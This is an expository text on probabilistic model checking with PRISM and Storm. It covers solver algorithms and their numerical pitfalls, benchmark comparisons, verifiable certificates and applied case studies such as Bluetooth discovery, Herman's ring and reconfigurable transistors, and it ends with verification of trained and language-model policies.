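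## How PRISM and Storm compute the values and how far to trust them

A model checker turns the model text into a table of states and transitions. It starts in the initial state, applies every command whose condition holds, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. According to Storm's website, most techniques need the full model in memory. A matrix that stores only the non-zero probabilities takes about 16 bytes per transition, so roughly a billion transitions would fill 16 GB of memory and leave no room for the results.

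A decision diagram can be much smaller because it stores identical parts of the transition table only once. It is a graph that tests the model's variables one after another. For the full Orchard board game, Volk and colleagues represented all 44,954 transitions in a diagram with 946 nodes. The saving depends on regularity in the model, and state values are usually less regular than transitions. PRISM's hybrid engine therefore keeps the transitions in a diagram and the values in an ordinary array.

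Next, graph analysis finds the states with probability 0 or 1 of reaching the goal, and those with infinite expected cost, using only which transitions exist. In the model where a repair can break the agent permanently, a search finds no route from "broken" to "done", so the expected cost from "work" is infinite and no arithmetic is necessary. For goals in linear temporal logic, the tool first combines the model with an automaton that tracks the formula. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the complexity of checking the full PRISM logic on MDPs as doubly exponential in the length of the formula but polynomial in the size of the model.

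### Value iteration and when to stop

The remaining states need numerical computation. Value iteration starts from 0 everywhere and applies the one-step equations repeatedly. For the maximum expected cost in the running example, where both "quick" and "careful" are available, the first rounds are:

| Round | "work" | "repair" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 3 | 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4 | 3 + 4.6 = 7.6 |
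| 4 | 5.52 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 8.52 |
| exact | 5.75 | 8.75 |

The error shrinks by a factor of five every two rounds. The simplest stopping rule ends the computation once no value changes by more than, say, one millionth of itself. That works here, but a small change can also mean that the values are converging slowly.

Suppose a system fails with probability one in ten million at each step, and each step costs 1. The expected cost until failure is 10,000,000. Value iteration adds slightly less than 1 per round, and after about 953,000 rounds this addition falls below one millionth of the running total. The program then stops and reports about 909,000, one eleventh of the true value.

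Hartmanns and colleagues constructed a model that misleads nearly every method. A token starts between a winning and a losing chain, each n states long. The action "move" advances the token by one state with probability 0.5 and otherwise sends it back to the start. "Jump" takes it straight to the end of one of the two chains, each with probability 0.5. The best policy, which jumps only in the last state before losing, wins with probability 2/3. At first "jump" looks better in every state, because the advantage of moving spreads back from the ends of the chains by only one state per round. For n = 20, simple value iteration in Storm and mcsta returned a maximum of 0.5 instead of 2/3 and a minimum of 0.247 instead of 1/3.

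### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration runs the same computation twice, once from below and once from above, and stops when the two results are close enough. For probabilities, the upper run can start at 1. For costs, the tool first has to find a finite upper bound. The two runs converge to the same value only if the equations have a single solution, so the tool first merges every maximal end component into one state.

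Sound value iteration obtains both bounds from one run, using the probability that a path is still undecided after the rounds so far. Optimistic value iteration runs the simple method, guesses slightly higher values and tests the guess with one more round. For the maximum in the running example, take 5.8 for "work" and 8.9 for "repair":

```
work:    max( 1 + 0.5 * 8.9,  4 + 0.2 * 8.9 ) = 5.78   <= 5.8
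repair:  3 + 5.8                              = 8.8    <= 8.9
```

Neither value rose, so further rounds can only lower them. The values converge to the true ones, so 5.8 is a proven upper bound. If either value had risen, the program would have continued iterating and guessed again.

### Policies, linear programs and fractions

Policy iteration picks a policy, solves the resulting chain, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. Suppose it starts with "careful" when computing the minimum in the running example, which gives 5.75 for "work" and 8.75 for "repair". One quick attempt followed by the old policy would give 1 + 0.5 × 8.75 = 5.375 for "work", so the program switches to "quick". The values are then 5 and 8. A careful attempt would now give 5.6 for "work", which is worse than 5, so the program stops with the exact answer.

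How exact policy iteration is depends on how the program solves each chain. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that even if the chain solver's error is at most ε, the final result can be off by more than ε. In their example, one action succeeds with probability 0.1. The other enters a loop that gains very little on each pass but eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. If the solver's error is larger than the gain from one pass, the first action can look better, and the program never switches to the second.

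Linear programming replaces the minimum in the equations with one inequality per action:

```
maximise    x(work) + x(repair)
subject to  x(work)   <= 1 + 0.5 * x(repair)
            x(work)   <= 4 + 0.2 * x(repair)
            x(repair) <= 3 + x(work)
```

The solution is again 5 and 8. Linear programming is the only one of the three methods with a polynomial bound on its running time, since value iteration and policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds. PRISM 4.11 added linear programming to the engine that stores models explicitly. Linear programming solvers accept small violations of the inequalities. On the two-chain model, Gurobi and HiGHS gave correct answers up to n = 18 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and up to n = 28 with 10⁻⁹. For every tolerance that Hartmanns and colleagues tried, some larger n produced a wrong answer.

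Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by computing with fractions, which can grow very long. Storm's `--exact` option enables it for supported models and properties, but can significantly increase the running time, according to Storm's documentation. On the two-chain model, Storm's exact engine was correct but slower.

### What the benchmarks found

Hartmanns and colleagues compared these methods on 80 problems chosen from several collections, 35 about probabilities and 45 about expected rewards. They kept only problems on which at least one method took more than 5 seconds and at least one finished within 120. Each run had 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A result counted as wrong if it differed from a known reference value by more than one part in a thousand, and 71 of the 80 problems had such a value. The results for Storm include:

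| Method in Storm | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple value iteration | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| interval iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| optimistic value iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| linear programming with Gurobi | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| policy iteration with exact fractions | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| linear programming with exact fractions (SoPlex) | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Simple value iteration was the fastest, but Hartmanns and colleagues recommend the optimistic variant as a default. The optimistic variant also solves more problems in the table, because simple value iteration gives wrong answers on five. The method with the best theoretical running time was among the slowest in practice.

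An implementation of a sound algorithm can still give wrong results. In mcsta, the optimistic, interval and sound variants of value iteration gave 2, 12 and 13 wrong results respectively. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these at least partly to bugs in the code that merges end components.

The ranking also depends on the models tested. On 200 numerically difficult models from a runtime-monitoring application, value iteration was often wrong, and policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better. Storing the states in a random order made value iteration two to eight times slower. Hartmanns and colleagues therefore suggest trying about four configurations when a particular model is the bottleneck.

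QComp, a friendly tool competition, began in 2019 with nine tools and basic properties. Every model checker that took part used some variant of value iteration by default, so the competition could not show whether the other methods deserved more attention. This was one reason for the comparison above.

### Results that a second program can check

A user who does not trust the solver can ask for a certificate, a short proof of the result that a simpler program can check. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of Storm that produces such certificates. A certificate consists mainly of a value for each state, and the checker applies the equations once to these values in exact arithmetic, as in the test of 5.8 and 8.9 above. A similar test of 5.7 and 8.6 gives a lower bound, so the maximum in the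 running example is between 5.7 and 5.8.

For some queries the values alone are not enough. With the free "wait" action, the minimum expected cost is still 5, but the values 1 for "work" and 4 for "repair" pass the round for an upper bound:

```
work:    min( 1 + 0.5 * 4,  4 + 0.2 * 4,  1 ) = 1   <= 1
repair:  3 + 1                                = 4   <= 4
```

The certificate for a minimum therefore also gives each state a number that bounds its distance to the goal, counting only paths that use actions whose one-step result does not exceed the claimed value. In "work", only "wait" meets this condition, and it never leads to "done", so no finite distance exists and the checker rejects the claim.

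Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that if a certificate passes the checks, its stated bounds are correct, and they generated the checking program from that proof. They certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Standard interval iteration often produced invalid certificates because rounding pushed some value slightly to the wrong side. Always rounding in the safe direction and mixing 5 per cent of the old value into each new one fixed most of these certificates.

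Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as exact policy iteration alone, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as interval iteration alone. A certificate can confirm the computed values, but no proof yet covers the step that turns the model text into a list of states. Certificates apply only to reachability probabilities and expected costs up to a goal, so a long-run average needs some other check.

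### Which cost queries each tool accepts

The table compares PRISM 4.11 with Storm 1.13, released in May 2026. Storm's properties page does not group operators by model type, so "listed" means only that the operator appears on that page.

| Query | PRISM 4.11 | Storm 1.13 |
|---|---|---|
| expected cost up to a goal, `F` | DTMC, CTMC, MDP | listed |
| expected cost up to a deadline, `C<=t` | DTMC, CTMC, MDP | listed |
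| expected cost at an instant, `I=t` | DTMC, CTMC, MDP | listed |
| total cost without end, `C` | DTMC, CTMC, MDP | not listed |
| cost until a co-safe formula holds | DTMC, CTMC, MDP | not listed |
| discounted cost | DTMC, MDP | not listed |
| long-run average | DTMC, CTMC | DTMC, CTMC, MDP, Markov automata |
| budget probability | with a counter in the model | built in |
| several objectives for one policy | MDP | listed for models with choices |

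A query missing from Storm's list may still work, since the list leaves out some features in the code, such as the quantile formula. PRISM also accepts probabilistic timed automata, while Storm accepts models whose probabilities contain unknown parameters. Storm can read PRISM's modelling language, so a user can often run the same file in both tools and compare the results.

Memory and time limit how large a model can be, and the limit depends on the query. In Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments, Storm usually produced a certificate within a minute for models of up to 100,000 states and usually ran out of time above ten million. Queries with several objectives take longer because the program solves the model once for each choice of weights. One Pareto curve took an hour and a half for a model with 2.5 million states.

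### A session with the Orchard game

Volk and colleagues' tutorial takes one model, the Orchard game, through the whole process. The game has four trees with four pieces of fruit each, and a raven that starts five steps away. In every round a player throws a die. Four faces each show a kind of fruit, and the player picks a piece of that kind if any is left. The fifth face shows a basket, which lets the player pick a piece of any kind, and the sixth moves the raven one step closer. The players win if they pick all the fruit before the raven arrives. Their only choice is which fruit to pick when the die shows the basket.

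With a reward of 1 for each throw, the first queries and their results are:

```
Pmax=? [ F "PlayersWon" ]                          0.6314
R{"rounds"}max=? [ F "PlayersWon" | "RavenWon" ]   22.34
R{"rounds"}min=? [ F "PlayersWon" | "RavenWon" ]   20.88
```

The second and third queries include defeat in the goal because the expected number of rounds until a win alone is infinite. The players' choices change the average length of the game by only about one and a half rounds.

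The budget query `Pmax=? [ F{"rounds"}<=k "PlayersWon" ]` returns the best probability of winning within k rounds. This probability is 0 up to k = 15, because 16 pieces of fruit take at least 16 rounds, and then rises towards 0.6314. A multi-objective query returns the longest expected game among all policies that win with probability at least 0.6. The result is below the unconstrained maximum of 22.34, so any policy that makes the game last as long as possible wins less than 60 per cent of the time.

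Storm can also return the policy and check further queries under it. Under the best policy for winning, the players pick all the cherries in time with probability 0.773, compared with 0.912 under a policy that aims only to do that. The best policy for winning that Storm computed had 15 layers when written as a decision tree. Volk and colleagues then let the tree test which kind of fruit has the most pieces left, and within a minute a search found a small tree whose rule is to pick that kind.

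The solvers' results for the probability of winning differed by at most one millionth. Value iteration took 0.015 seconds, optimistic value iteration 0.018 and policy iteration 0.24. With the precision setting loosened from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815 instead of 0.6314. Merging states that behave identically removed 95 per cent of the states, because the game's fruit trees are interchangeable. But on almost all of Hartmanns and colleagues' 80 problems, finding such states took more time than it saved.

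### When the probabilities are uncertain

A solver error of one millionth matters little if the die is slightly unfair. An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Volk and colleagues replaced each 1/6 in the Orchard game with the range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best policy wins with probability 0.7961 if the die's probabilities are the most favourable to the players within that range, and 0.4315 if they are the least favourable. Volk and colleagues observe that this change to the die matters much more than the players' strategy.

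To compute the lower number, value iteration uses the worst allowed probabilities in each round. It gives every face its minimum of 5/36, then splits the remaining 6/36 equally among the three faces that are worst for the players, adding 2/36 to each. The raven is always one of these faces, but the other two change as the trees empty, so the calculation allows the die's bias to shift during the game. For a single die with a fixed bias within the same ranges, the value must lie between 0.4315 and 0.7961, and the true range of values may be narrower.

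Parametric models can express that every throw uses the same die, because one unknown parameter can appear in many transitions. The win probability is then a formula in that parameter. The formula is already very large for the 90-state version of the game, but Storm can check whether a property holds for all parameter values in a region without computing the formula.

Uncertainty can change which policy is best. In the running example, suppose that tests have shown only that "quick" succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and "careful" with one between 0.75 and 0.85:

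| Policy | Expected cost, best case | Expected cost, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| always "quick" | 3.67 | 7 |
| always "careful" | 5.24 | 6.33 |

At the original estimates of 0.5 and 0.8, "quick" has the lower cost, at 5 against 5.75. For an operator who needs a guarantee over the whole range, "careful" is the better choice, and the lowest limit it is certain to meet is 6.33.

### When the policy cannot see the whole state

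An MDP policy may depend on the whole state, including things that a real agent could not observe. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) groups states into observations, and the policy may use only the observations and actions so far. Volk and colleagues hid the number of pieces left on each tree and showed the players only which kinds were still available. The result was again 0.6314, because players who know how much fruit there was at the start can keep count.

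In a variant of the game, someone steals fruit at random before play begins. This makes the game easier, but the players no longer know the starting numbers. The best policy wins with probability 0.6657 with full information and 0.6599 without it. A bound verified for the best policy of an ordinary MDP can therefore fail when the real agent has less information than that policy uses. But a bound that holds for every policy of the MDP still holds when information is hidden.

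Exact analysis of POMDPs is undecidable in general, so Storm computes a lower and an upper bound on the value. It does this by exploring beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states the agent might be in. For the Orchard game, the two bounds agreed to five decimal places.

### Estimating by simulation

Statistical model checking estimates the answer from simulated runs of the model, so it does not need to store all the states. PRISM has a simulation engine for this. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the model.

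Expected costs are harder to estimate from samples because a few rare runs can account for most of the cost. The erratic agent has a mean cost of 5, but a sample of 100 runs misses its rare loss of 500 with probability 0.37, and the estimated mean is then 0. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a mean only if the cost of a run has a known upper limit. With a limit of 500, the inequality requires about 1.8 million runs to estimate this mean to within 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence.

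On an MDP, the program also has to search for a good policy. PLASMA Lab's *Reward estimation for MDPs* describes a tool that estimates minimum and maximum expected rewards this way. The search may miss the best or worst policy, as may the sampling method for several objectives in the previous sections.

Simulation can also work when the transition probabilities are unknown. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests algorithms that are given only the possible transitions and learn the rest from runs. For ten random MDPs and variants of a game with two dice, the algorithms had to decide whether the maximum probability of an event was below a threshold. They did this twice for each model, with one threshold below the true value and one above it. Every answer was correct, although the permitted error rate was 5 per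 cent, which suggests that the algorithms drew more samples than they needed.

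## What has been verified with cost queries

The 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues sorts about 400 application papers from PRISM's online bibliography by field. The oldest group analyses randomised algorithms and communication protocols. Papers on security, cell biology, safety-critical devices, hardware, software architectures and robots followed, and a few recent ones deal with football tactics or US Supreme Court cases. Early papers mostly check an existing design, whereas many recent ones use an MDP to find a policy for a robot or a cloud service.

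The survey does not count the papers that use costs. Fourteen of the cases it describes can be classified by the quantity computed, using either the survey or the original paper. Seven depend at least partly on a cost: Herman's algorithm, Bluetooth discovery, a certified e-mail protocol, reconfigurable transistors, thermal scheduling on multi-core processors, mobile robots and the court study. The other seven need only probabilities: an airbag, pacemakers, railway infrastructure, a fault-tolerant circuit design, an industrial control system, the procedures of a pharmacy and football tactics. That suggests about half of the papers use costs, but the survey's examples were chosen to illustrate the range of uses, so the share among all 400 papers may be quite different. The survey describes the typical specification for safety-critical systems as a fairly simple PCTL or CSL query.

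The line between the two groups is thin in reliability work. The probability that a system fails within a year is a P query, while the mean time to failure is a cost query, `R{"time"}=? [ F "fail" ]`. Engineers can even obtain a variance from the R operator, although it returns only expected values. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *PRISM*, do this for a queue with one reward structure for its length and another for the square of its length:

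```
R{"size_sq"}=? [ I=t ] - pow(R{"size"}=? [ I=t ], 2)
```

If the queue is equally likely to be empty or to hold four jobs, its mean length is 2 and its mean square length is 8, so the variance is 8 − 2² = 4. This method fails for a total cost, because the squares of the costs of the individual steps do not add up to the square of the total.

### Choosing a network address

The zeroconf protocol lets a device join a small network that has no server to hand out addresses. The device picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and sends a few messages, called probes, asking whether another device already uses it. If a reply arrives, the device picks again; otherwise it keeps the address. Since messages can get lost, two devices may end up with the same address. Sending more probes makes this less likely but lengthens the wait.

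Andova and colleagues used the protocol to illustrate PRCTL. It is also one of the PRISM case studies listed in Kwiatkowska's *Probabilistic Model Checking of Randomised Distributed Protocols using PRISM* (2006), along with FireWire, Ethernet, WiFi and Zigbee.

A simplified DTMC shows what the cost query contributes. Suppose that 1,000 devices are already on the network, so a random address is taken with probability q = 1,000/65,024, or about 0.015. If the address is taken, each probe goes unanswered with probability p = 0.01. A probe costs 1, for the waiting time, and a collision costs E. With n probes, the chain has n + 3 states, and the expected cost x until the device has an address satisfies

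```
x = (1-q) * n  +  q * ( 1 + p + ... + p^(n-1)  +  p^n * E  +  (1 - p^n) * x )
```

| Probes | Expected cost, E = 1 million | Expected cost, E = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1,564 |
| 3 | 3.03 | 18.63 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 4.17 |
| 5 | 5.02 | 5.02 |

Three probes are best in the first case and four in the second. The cost query gives an optimum only after someone assigns a cost to a collision. The optimum depends only weakly on that cost here, since raising it a thousandfold adds just one probe. A query for the collision probability alone could not determine the best number of probes, because every further probe lowers that probability.

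### Bluetooth device discovery

In *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery*, Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues asked how long one Bluetooth device can take to find another, which it must do before the two can communicate. The searching device sends on 32 frequencies, switching between two groups of 16 every 2.56 seconds. The other device repeatedly listens on a single frequency for 11.25 milliseconds and then sleeps for about 0.63 seconds. Its frequency changes every 1.28 seconds. If it hears a message, it replies, then waits for a random time before listening again, so that replies from two devices answering at once do not keep colliding.

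Their model is a DTMC with one searching and one listening device, in which each step lasts 312.5 microseconds. The two devices can begin in any of about 17 billion combinations of clock positions, and nobody knows how likely each one is. Duflot and colleagues therefore computed the expected time for every starting state and took the maximum. In PRISM's current syntax the query reads:

```
filter(max, R{"time"}=? [ F replies=1 ], "init")
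```

They split the problem into 32 models, one for each frequency on which the listener may begin:

| | One reply | Two replies |
|---|---|---|
| States per model | 3.4 billion | 56 billion |
| Time to build a model | under 1 minute | about 80 minutes |
| Time to solve it | 1–2 seconds | about 165 minutes |
| Shortest expected time | 0.000625 s | 0.0456 s |
| Longest expected time | 2.5716 s | 5.177 s |

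The listener makes no random choice before its first reply, so the 2.57 seconds are an exact worst case. The 5.18 seconds are an average over the random waiting times, from the worst starting state, so a single run can take longer.

In the worst case the listener sleeps four times before its first reply. PRISM also returned the starting states that lead to this, and Duflot and colleagues traced one of them step by step. The listener begins just after the other device has sent on the listener's frequency for the last time before dropping it. On the next three attempts, the listener's frequency is again missing from the group in use, and only the fifth attempt succeeds. If all starting states are equally likely, the listener sleeps four times in about 12 per cent of cases. A simulation would also find these cases, but the exhaustive calculation proves that the listener never sleeps a fifth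 time.

The cost operator let Duflot and colleagues use much smaller models. While the listener sleeps, nothing random happens for 2,012 steps, so they replaced these steps with a single transition of cost 2,012, which leaves the elapsed time unchanged. Together with similar simplifications, this cut one model from 941 billion states to 3.4 billion, and the time to solve it from over 15 hours to 2 seconds.

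The results also showed that the waits for the two replies are not independent. A listener that has slept before its first reply is less likely to sleep before the second. Deriving the time for two replies from the time for one by assuming independence therefore slightly underestimates the probability that the listener never sleeps, giving 0.455 instead of the exact 0.461.

Duflot and colleagues also modelled the previous version of the standard, in which a device replied only to every second message. The new version raised the probability of a first reply without any sleep from 0.25 to 0.50, as its designers intended. Duflot and colleagues left interference and additional listeners out of the analysis and did not test it against measurements of real devices.

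### A ring that repairs itself

In some networks, the processes are arranged in a ring and pass around a token that gives its holder permission to act. A fault can create extra tokens, which Herman's algorithm removes. At every step, each process that holds a token keeps it or passes it to its neighbour, with probability 0.5 each, and two tokens that meet disappear. If the number of tokens is odd at the start, it stays odd, and with probability 1 a single token eventually remains.

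In the smallest case, with three processes and three tokens, all three tokens remain after a step only if every process keeps its token or every process passes it on, which has probability 0.25. Otherwise one token is left. The expected number of steps x therefore satisfies x = 1 + 0.25x, so x = 4/3.

McIver and Morgan, in *An elementary proof that Herman's Ring is Θ(N2)*, showed that the expected time for three tokens in a ring of any size N is exactly 4abc/N steps, where a, b and c are the distances between the tokens. It is longest when the tokens are evenly spaced, at 4/27 × N², or about 0.148 × N². They conjectured in 2005 that no other starting position has a longer expected time, however many tokens it has, even though more tokens need more collisions.

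Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2012), in *Probabilistic Verification of Herman's Self-Stabilisation Algorithm*, checked the conjecture for every odd ring size up to 21. The model is a DTMC with one bit per process, so a ring of N processes has 2^N states, and every state is a possible start. With a cost of 1 per step, the query is:

```
filter(max, R{"time"}=? [ F "stable" ], "init")
```

| Processes | States | Worst-case expected steps in PRISM | Formula for three evenly spaced tokens |
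|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 9 | 512 | 12.000 | 12 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 33.333 | 33.333 |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 65.331 | 65.333 |

In the last row, PRISM's value is slightly too low, as expected when an iteration stops a little early. The largest model has more than 10 billion transitions, and PRISM could handle it because decision diagrams exploit the regularity of the ring. In rings of size 21, the worst-case expected repair time falls from 65.3 steps with three tokens to 63.2 with five and 61.2 with seven.

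Such checks cannot prove a statement about all ring sizes, however many are run. Over the following years, mathematicians lowered the proven upper limit from 0.64 × N² to 0.156 × N², until Bruna, Grigore and colleagues (2015) proved a limit of 4/27 × N² for every ring in *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture*. They mention considerable experimental evidence for the conjecture.

Their proof uses the same idea as the upper bounds in the section on solvers. It relies on a function V of the token positions such that one step plus the expected value of V after that step is never more than the current value of V. Any such V that is non-negative once a single token remains is an upper bound on the expected time. Solvers check this inequality on a list of numbers for one model, whereas Bruna and colleagues prove it for a formula that covers all rings. For three tokens, V can be 4abc/N itself. For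 more tokens, they started from a similar polynomial in the distances, which alone gives only a bound of N²/6, and subtracted a second polynomial.

PRISM also showed that with a biased coin, which the conjecture does not cover, three evenly spaced tokens are not always the worst start. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that a suitable bias shortens the worst-case time. PRISM could check correctness alone on larger rings, because it depends only on which transitions exist. In under a second, it confirmed that a ring of 31 processes, with over 2 billion states, always recovers with probability 1.

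### Circuits with reconfigurable transistors

An ordinary transistor has a fixed polarity, P or N, which determines whether a low or high voltage switches it on. A reconfigurable transistor can change its polarity while the circuit is running, so a circuit may need fewer of them. These devices are still at an early stage of research. In *Quantitative Characterization of Reconfigurable Transistor Logic Gates*, Raitza, Märcker and colleagues (2020) used probabilistic model checking to compare possible circuits before anyone can manufacture them.

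A program translates a circuit diagram into a PRISM model. The model rounds the voltage at each point in the circuit to one of finitely many levels, and the transistor equations determine the voltages at the next time step. The model is an MDP if the inputs may change arbitrarily and a DTMC if they change with given probabilities. The circuit studied is the minority gate, whose output is 1 when at most one of its three inputs is 1. With one input fixed at 0, it computes NAND of the other two, and with that input fixed at 1, it computes NOR. An automatic search found 15 sensible designs for the gate.

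The worst-case delay is the largest number of steps between a change of the inputs and the final change of the output. This is a maximum cost up to a goal, with a cost of 1 per step. Because the circuit is deterministic, computing this cost amounts to finding a longest path. When all three inputs may change, the fastest design uses only fixed-polarity transistors, takes 36 picoseconds and dissipates at most about 21 microwatts. The lowest-power design is reconfigurable, takes 50% longer and dissipates about 6 microwatts.

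The ranking changes if one input is used only to select between NAND and NOR. The reconfigurable design is then less than 1 picosecond slower than the fixed one, dissipates about 13 microwatts less, and uses half as many transistors. Because the best design depends on how often each input changes, Raitza and colleagues also computed the average delay and average energy per operation for two kinds of use. In one, every input switches with probability 0.5 whenever the circuit has settled. In the other, the selecting input switches with probability 0.0001. *Exploring Standard-Cell Designs for Reconfigurable Nanotechnologies* later applied the same approach to a gate that computes the XOR of three inputs.

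Raitza and colleagues tested their model against more detailed simulations because there were no finished circuits to measure. For a pair of inverters, the model gave a delay of about 10 picoseconds, and a physical simulation of the device gave about 12. This difference exceeds the gap of under 1 picosecond between the two leading designs, so the model is not accurate enough to show which is faster. The difference in power, a factor of up to 3.5, is much less likely to come from the model's simplifications.

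### Processors and robots

The survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues reports a study that models the temperature of multi-core processors as an MDP. The study uses energy-utility quantiles to weigh performance against reliability when scheduling work. One such quantile is the least energy that delivers a required amount of work with probability 0.95. The queries also include conditional probabilities and limits on the ratio of a cost to a benefit.

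Mobile robots can use a model checker as part of their control software. In the STRANDS project, robots worked for long periods in offices and care homes. Each time they updated their map of the building, the software solved a new multi-objective query on an MDP and followed the resulting policy. Such queries can trade mission time against battery use. The models have to be small enough to solve again whenever the map changes.

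An MDP for several robots and people soon becomes too large for this. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning*, give this as the reason why tools such as PRISM and Storm often handle only small planning problems. Their example is a vineyard in Portugal where two workers and two robots move between nine places in a row of vines. Only people harvest grapes and only robots monitor the plants, but either can photograph leaves to identify the variety of a vine:

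| | Cost of one attempt | Probability of success | Retries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker identifies a vine | 5 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Robot identifies a vine | 1 | 0.97 | 10 |

The whole mission must succeed with probability at least 0.95. If robots get one attempt at each of two vines, they identify both with probability 0.97² = 0.94, which is too low. Allowing one retry per vine raises the probability to 0.998. With retries, a robot's expected cost per vine is about 1/0.97 = 1.03, compared with 5/0.99 = 5.05 for a worker.

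Vázquez and colleagues first use an ordinary planner, which ignores chance, to find a workable plan. Their program then adds retries and success probabilities to this plan to produce a Markov model with adjustable parameters. A genetic algorithm varies the parameters, and a model checker computes the cost and the probability of success for the candidates. The search returns a set of plans with different trade-offs between the two. If something goes wrong during the mission, the program switches to another plan from the set, and searches again only if none fits. The genetic search does not guarantee the best plans, but the cost and success probability of each plan it returns come from an exact analysis of the model.

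### Where the numbers in the models come from

Bluetooth and Herman's algorithm suit this method unusually well because their specifications contain the probabilities, so the modeller doesn't have to estimate them. A Bluetooth device draws its waiting time uniformly from 128 values, and a process in Herman's ring tosses a fair coin. The cost is also clear, because both analyses count time steps. The models have billions of states or transitions, but they consist of a few simple parts with a regular structure, so decision diagrams can store them compactly.

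The vineyard model lacks these advantages. Its success probabilities are estimates, and its costs are scores from 1 to 5 that put a worker's fatigue and a robot's battery on the same scale. The plan with the lowest total cost therefore depends on how the modeller compares fatigue with battery. For identifying vines, this comparison hardly matters, since a worker would be the lower-cost choice only if an attempt cost less than about 1.02.

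Zeroconf falls between these cases. Its designers fix the number of addresses and probes, and the waiting time is easy to count, but the rate of lost messages depends on the network, and the cost assigned to a collision depends on the user. The certified e-mail study is similar, since it relates the cost of transmission to the error rate, which depends on the connection.

According to the survey, probabilistic model checking revealed a flaw in an earlier published analysis of NAND multiplexing, a fault-tolerant circuit design. This result concerned a probability rather than a cost, but it resembles the Bluetooth finding about dependent waiting times because in both cases an exhaustive calculation corrected a hand-made simplification of the same system.

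### Comparing predictions with measurements

Biology offers the clearest comparisons with experiments. The models are mostly CTMCs in which each reaction between molecules has a rate. To find the expected number of molecules of a protein after 5 minutes, the modeller gives each state a reward equal to the number of molecules and asks for the instantaneous reward:

```
R{"protein"}=? [ I=300 ]
```

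The mechanisms inside a cell are often poorly understood, so a model of them is a hypothesis that experiments can show to be wrong. One project modelled a signalling pathway that responds to a growth factor, and experiments later confirmed the model's predictions, according to the survey and to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker in *PRISM 4.0*. Two other studies, on heat treatment for cancer and on how sperm cells navigate, reproduced what researchers already believed or had observed. This is weaker evidence than a prediction made before the experiment, because a modeller who knows the result can adjust the model until it fits.

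The survey reports one robot study with a trial outside the laboratory, in which Budd and colleagues (2022) built a planning system for autonomous underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors in the sea. The system uses probabilistic model checking to compute policies, which outperformed the existing hand-designed ones in the trial. This is a practical success, but the trial tested something different from the growth-factor experiments. A policy can outperform others even if the model's cost estimate is wrong, as long as the model ranks the policies correctly. Checking an upper limit on cost would require comparing the computed value with the cost measured over many missions.

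## Checking trained policies and language-model agents

The models in the previous section contain rules that people wrote down, such as the timing of a Bluetooth device. A neural network's behaviour instead depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what it will do in a given situation by reading them. Researchers can still apply PRISM and Storm by running the network inside a known MDP, fitting a Markov model to logs of its behaviour, or treating its output probabilities as a Markov chain.

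### Running a policy inside a known MDP

If a trained network's policy is memoryless, a program can query the network for its action in each state. COOL-MC, a 2022 tool that combines reinforcement learning with Storm, starts in the initial state, gets the policy's action, adds every state to which this action can lead, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result is the DTMC that the policy induces, which Storm checks like any other DTMC. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture.

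Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, put a language model in the place of the trained network. Their program turns each state into a written prompt, with the taxi's position and remaining fuel, for example, and translates the reply into an action. Fixed random seeds make the same prompt always produce the same reply. They compared five small open models with policies trained by reinforcement learning:

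| Event | Five language models | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| a taxi runs out of fuel | 0 for two models, 1 for three | 0 |
| an agent on a frozen lake falls into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| a trader goes bankrupt | 0 for three models, 0.15 for one, no result within 5 hours for one | 0 |

These are probabilities of one bad event, and the 0 in the middle row is misleading. The lake is a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes. The policy with a result of 0 reaches only four states, but every route from start to goal passes through at least seven squares, so the agent never reaches the goal. A query for the expected number of steps, `R{"steps"}=? [ F "goal" ]`, would have returned infinity.

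Generating the language model's replies takes most of the computing time. A model that reasons at length before answering needed more than four hours for a lake with 17 states, while another model needed three seconds. Each taxi chain has at most 11 states, and each state has one successor, so the chain describes a single run and the probability can only be 0 or 1.

In Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, much stronger language models write the weights of a small policy network directly, without any training. This is possible because a few neurons can express a simple rule exactly. Let relu(z) be z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Then, for a whole number f and a constant c,

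```
relu(f - c + 1) - relu(f - c)   =   1 if f >= c,  and 0 otherwise
```

Two neurons can therefore test whether the fuel is at least 4, and a neuron in the next layer can combine several such tests into one rule. The language model receives the PRISM text of the task and the required formula. Storm computes the probability under the resulting policy. If the probability is too low, the language model receives it with a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, then edits the weights.

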